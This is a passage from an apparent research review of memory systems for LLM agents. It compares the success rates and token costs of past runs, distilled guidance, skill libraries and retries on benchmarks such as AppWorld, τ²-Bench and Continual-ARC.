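| ALFWorld (household) | 52.2, 76 | 73.1, 235 | 76.1, 238 | 62.7, 254 | 73.9, 260 | 47.0, 1,226 |
| WebShop (web) | 45.9, 9 | 38.4, 37 | 44.5, 38 | 34.3, 40 | 39.5, 65 | 42.5, 298 |
| Mind2Web (web) | 48.5, 3 | 45.3, 10 | 47.9, 6 | 49.9, 11 | 47.0, 14 | 43.6, 62 |
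| BigCodeBench (programming) | 16.9, 0.6 | 21.6, 5 | 20.3, 9 | 14.9, 14 | 20.3, 63 | 11.5, 29 |
| AppWorld (tool use) | 12.5, 278 | 22.6, 340 | 14.3, 317 | 14.3, 384 | 22.6, 389 | 10.7, 662 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 61.0, 154 | 69.0, 395 | 62.0, 396 | 51.0, 382 | 78.0, 424 | 55.0, 1,334 |

On web tasks, agents given distilled guidance outscored agents given past runs in six of eight comparisons, by up to 6.1 points. But past runs were easy to beat because they had lowered scores below those of an agent with no memory. Of the eight distilled results, only ReasoningBank on Mind2Web also beat the agent with no memory, by 1.4 points and with more than three times the tokens.

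On tool use, most of the distilled memories helped less than past runs did. Memp and ReasoningBank each scored 8.3 points lower on AppWorld, or about 49 of its 585 tasks, and SkillPro did worse than no memory. G-Memory, which also retrieves condensed runs, was the exception, matching past runs on AppWorld and beating them by nine points on τ²-Bench, a set of 100 customer-service tasks. The others probably did worse because tool use depends on exact command names and data formats, which an old run contains and a general strategy leaves out.

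Agents used more tokens with every type of memory than without memory on every benchmark. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) found the same for all the memory agents it tested. Of the four benchmarks that count solved tasks, only AppWorld took fewer tokens per solved task with memory, at about 1.5 million with past runs and 2.2 million without memory.

These totals include the tokens used to build the library, spread over the test tasks, so they overstate what someone whose agent already has a history would use. ALFWorld had 300 training tasks and 134 test tasks. If a training task took as many tokens as a test task without memory, gathering the experience accounts for about 170,000 of the 235,000 tokens per test task. The test run itself then took about 65,000, compared with 76,000 without memory. By the same estimate, past runs reduced the tokens used per test task from 154,000 to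 120,000 on τ²-Bench, changed them little on AppWorld and roughly doubled them on WebShop. Old records can therefore save tokens on long tasks if they already exist, but running extra tasks to collect them would use more tokens than they saved here.

### A lower average is not the same as a cap

A budget can limit average usage across many tasks, or it can stop each run at a fixed point. Suppose each run stops after 20 turns, and one task needs 10 turns while another needs 30. A card that shortens the first task to four turns lowers the average, but the agent still fails the second. The agent would finish both if a card shortened the second task to 20 turns. Average savings, such as those reported for TRS cards, don't measure how many more problems a model would solve under a per-run limit.

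Results from *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* show that the two kinds of budget can favour different choices. Its experiments ran one model with four memory set-ups on the same retail tasks from τ²-Bench. Recuris, the paper's own system, combines notes on the current task with skills chosen from a library. The last column below is calculated from the published averages and assumes an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

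| Memory | Success | Tokens per run | Tokens per success | Successes from 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 67,315 | 115,833 | 86 |
| Notes on the current task only | 82.0% | 83,938 | 102,341 | 98 |
| Whole skill library in the prompt | 65.6% | 96,289 | 146,849 | 68 |
| Recuris | 83.6% | 84,275 | 100,865 | 99 |

Recuris used 25% more tokens per run than the agent without memory but 13% fewer per success, so it is the better choice when runs share a pool of tokens. A cap of 70,000 tokens per run would cut off its average run and turn some of its successes into failures, though the averages don't show how many. Most of the improvement came from notes on the current task, and the stored skills added only another 1.5 points.

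A direct test would run one agent with and without cards at several token limits, say 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 per task, and compare success rates at each. Such tests seem to be rare, and the closest existing ones fix only part of the budget or leave out the agent without memory.

*MemComposer* (2026) trains a model to choose which memories to combine, and compares methods by how much memory text they use. On retail tasks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it reached 60.0% with 9,200 memory tokens per task. A simple similarity search reached 57.5% with 24,300, and no other method exceeded 51.2% within 9,200 tokens. This supports choosing memories carefully over adding more text, though the gap was largest in retail. The comparison doesn't limit tokens or calls in the rest of the run.

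*COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives its own system and three versions of ReasoningBank the same total of six million tokens. The comparison includes no agent without memory, so it can rank these memory methods but can't show whether any of them does better than using the same number of tokens without memory. The published material also doesn't include a breakdown of the tokens used for building the memory and for solving tasks.

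### Spending the same tokens on another attempt

Instead of using a card, an agent can retry the task. If each result can be checked reliably, the average compute needed to retry until success equals the compute per solved task, so a card is the better choice only if it lowers that amount.

This assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is often wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from five plain attempts, whereas on ReasoningBank's shopping tasks five attempts produced a correct answer much more often than one did. Retrying helps when failures vary from run to run, while a card is more useful when the agent makes the same mistake every time.

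Figures from Jayaram and colleagues allow a rough comparison between guidelines and retries on AppWorld. The guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 79.8% to 89.3%, but also raised its token use from 148,000 to about 263,000 per task. About 32 of the 168 tasks switch outcome between identical runs, roughly half in each direction, so a second run should succeed on about 16 tasks that the first failed. If runs without memory vary that much, retrying each failed task once would also bring the success rate to about 89%. Only a fifth of the tasks would need a second run, so the average would be about 180,000 tokens per task, or somewhat more if failed runs are long.

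By this estimate, a second attempt gets the same result with less inference, but it requires knowing which runs failed. AppWorld's automated tests identify the failed runs, though many users have no equivalent. Guidelines help without that information.

The software around the model can matter as much as the memory. DeepSeek-V3.2 without any memory solved 72.0% of tasks with 221,000 tokens when it ran in the software of ACE, a rival memory system. That is 7.8 points lower than in Jayaram and colleagues' own software, and a reader who compared only the two systems' final scores would attribute the gap to memory. With gpt-oss-120b, their system's apparent lead of 1.2 points over ACE was no larger than the difference between two identical runs. Jayaram and colleagues therefore call the two systems tied on accuracy, with theirs using one-seventh as many tokens.

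*ArcMemo* (2025) stores concepts for solving grid puzzles. Without retries, its memory system solved 48.0% of puzzles with one attempt and 56.7% with two, counting a puzzle as solved if either attempt was right. Updating the memory during the test lowered the one-attempt score to 46.3%. After two retries, the update raised the score by 1.7 points with one attempt and 2.3 points with two. The second attempt added several times as many points as the update, but this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of having a memory.

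More attempts don't always help either. In *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026), which involves no stored memory, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 92.5% with five times the token budget, then fell to 82.0% with ten times, because failed attempts stayed in the prompt and interfered with later ones. On 23 mathematics problems that the smaller model had failed, GPT-4o solved 73.9% from a fresh prompt and 39.1% when the prompt included the failed reasoning. A retry should therefore start with a clean prompt, and it is risky to store an unedited record of a failure as a memory.

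### A small model with a stronger model's memory

A small model that fails most tasks has few successes to learn from. In *Agent Memory Distillation* (AMD), Kim and colleagues address this by giving small models memories that a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, wrote from its own successful runs. The four small models had about four or eight billion parameters and were not retrained.

AMD supplies three kinds of memory. A workflow is a short text plan for the whole task. A subtask memory shows working code for one step, such as logging in, and the response it produced. A function memory is a correct example of a single command, which the agent sees only after that command fails.

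The 27.2-point gain on AppWorld given in the abstract is the average for the four student models. Qwen3-4B gained 34.5 points, nearly matching its teacher, which solved 50.0% of tasks. The table shows where that gain came from.

| Memory given to Qwen3-4B | AppWorld success |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| AMD memories from the student's own runs | 16.1% |
| ReasoningBank items from the teacher's runs | 10.7% |
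| Teacher's workflows | 22.0% |
| Workflows and subtask code | 47.0% |
| Workflows, subtask code and function examples | 49.4% |
| All three kinds, written as text only | 26.2% |

The workflow, the part most like a strategy card, added seven points on its own. Working code for each step added another 25. When Kim and colleagues replaced only the subtask code with text descriptions, success fell from 49.4% to 23.2%, but workflows worked better as text than as code. A small model seems able to follow a general plan but often can't turn "log in first" into a correct series of commands. For such a model, a card's *do* field may need a working example.

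In these main tests, an agent could retrieve a memory made from the same task it was attempting. Kim and colleagues ran two further tests to remove that advantage. When they built the memory from one part of AppWorld and tested on the rest, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 16.1% to 41.1%. When they used the whole benchmark but blocked each task's own memory, it rose from 14.9% to 46.4%. These figures may still overstate transfer, because blocking a task's own memory leaves the agent with memories from the other variants in the same AppWorld scenario. But the gain is too large to be chance, because the success rate varied by less than a percentage point over five repeats of the main test.

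The average run also fell from 23.8 turns to 14.9, which would help under a cap on turns. Kim and colleagues do not report token counts, though, and the agent makes an extra call to split each task into up to six steps, then rereads the retrieved plan and code at every turn.

Success fell steadily from 49.4% to 33.3% as the number of memories retrieved per step rose from one to five. A stronger teacher didn't always produce better results. GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the tasks itself, but its memories brought Qwen3-4B only to 47.0%, slightly less than those from GPT-5-mini. The larger Qwen3-8B did benefit from the stronger teacher, reaching 58.9% with GPT-5.5's memories and 51.8% with GPT-5-mini's. Memory helped these small students, whereas the strongest models in REM lost accuracy with it, but the small students also had far more room to improve.

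### A stored rule that rarely reaches the agent

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested memory under a cap on feedback. In each puzzle, the agent has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. It gets one penalty point for each worked example it requests and each wrong answer, with at most eight of each, and all 16 points if it fails the puzzle. The same 25 rules recur across a series of 200 puzzles, always with a new grid, so a stored answer is useless but a stored rule could let the agent avoid every penalty point. This budget resembles that of an agent that has to ask a person for help, and it doesn't count tokens.

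The researchers then froze each memory and tested the agent on new grids for the 25 familiar rules. The table shows how much of the feedback cost each method saved compared with wiping its memory before every puzzle.

| What the system keeps | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | −1% | 25% |
| Notes, with expert instructions on what to store | 3% | 74% |
| Notes from GLM, with expert instructions for both models | 34% | n/a |
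| Every example the agent has paid for | 37% | 44% |
| A checked program for each rule | 65% | 81% |

With their own notes, both models saved less than a simple, free cache that replayed old examples. GLM had written a rule in words for every puzzle type, but the agent software, prime-agent, showed it only six entries per session and chose them before the puzzle was given. GLM saw the right rule on 40 of 154 returns (26%). Every puzzle came with an identifier for its rule, so a lookup by identifier could have found the right entry without a search by meaning.

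Other failures happened earlier, when the agent stored its notes. Lenton and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna in three agent programs. In prime-agent, it never marked a note for use in later sessions. In hermes-agent, it loaded its stored skills every time, but they held general advice that saved nothing. In openclaw, no note reached long-term memory. All three set-ups saved 62% to 72% when the model was instructed to write, check, save and reuse a program for each rule.

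GLM's notes alone saved the smaller Qwen model only 6%, and it needed the expert instructions as well. Written notes produced savings on familiar work in these tests, but no form of them measurably helped either model on 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Training Qwen to imitate GLM's replies saved 29% on those puzzles, partly because Qwen learned to use the agent software.

### Choosing what to keep and what to load

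Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent has to decide what to store before it knows what it will need. It examines several layers of memory, from raw records to linked topic pages, and a process called dreaming, in which a model reviews old memory to reorganise it and correct mistakes.

A Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that the effect of memory depended on the model and its instructions. On 25 questions about company documents, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and search, and 53% with search alone. The wiki had no clear advantage on a task that mostly required finding a single document, and it took extra computation to build and maintain. This is consistent with *Memory Tax*, in which reorganising records helps when an answer combines several sources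 but adds little when one search would find it.

Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an experiment where an older model accumulated 413 memory files while a newer one kept ten and got much further. The newer model might have done better with any number of files, so this doesn't show that keeping fewer files helped. In a comparison more useful for a small budget, explicit instructions about memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Lorica adds that stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules, so instructions that help one model may need changing for the next.

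An agent with a library also has to recognise which entry fits. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to measure how much of a skill's value is lost at this step. A skill here is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, and the agent initially sees only its name and a short description. Each task runs with no skill, with a skill picked by a person, and with a library from which the agent must choose. Each condition runs with memory off and on, and the benchmark records success, cost, rounds and time separately.

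SkillBuffBench has no results yet, but SkillsBench provides evidence that the right skill can help. Dong and colleagues note that hand-picked skills raised its average score by 16.6 points over 87 tasks but lowered scores on 13 of them. Skills that the models wrote themselves did not match that gain.

The new design would answer several open questions about small budgets. It gives every condition the same limits on rounds, time and tokens, and it reports the cost per successful run. But it uses a single set of limits, so it won't show how the value of a skill changes as the budget shrinks. It has only four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology. Its confidence intervals come from repeatedly sampling four tasks with replacement from those four, which can produce only 35 combinations. Even with 3,168 planned runs across 11 models, the intervals will be of little use for predicting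 results on other kinds of work until more tasks are added.
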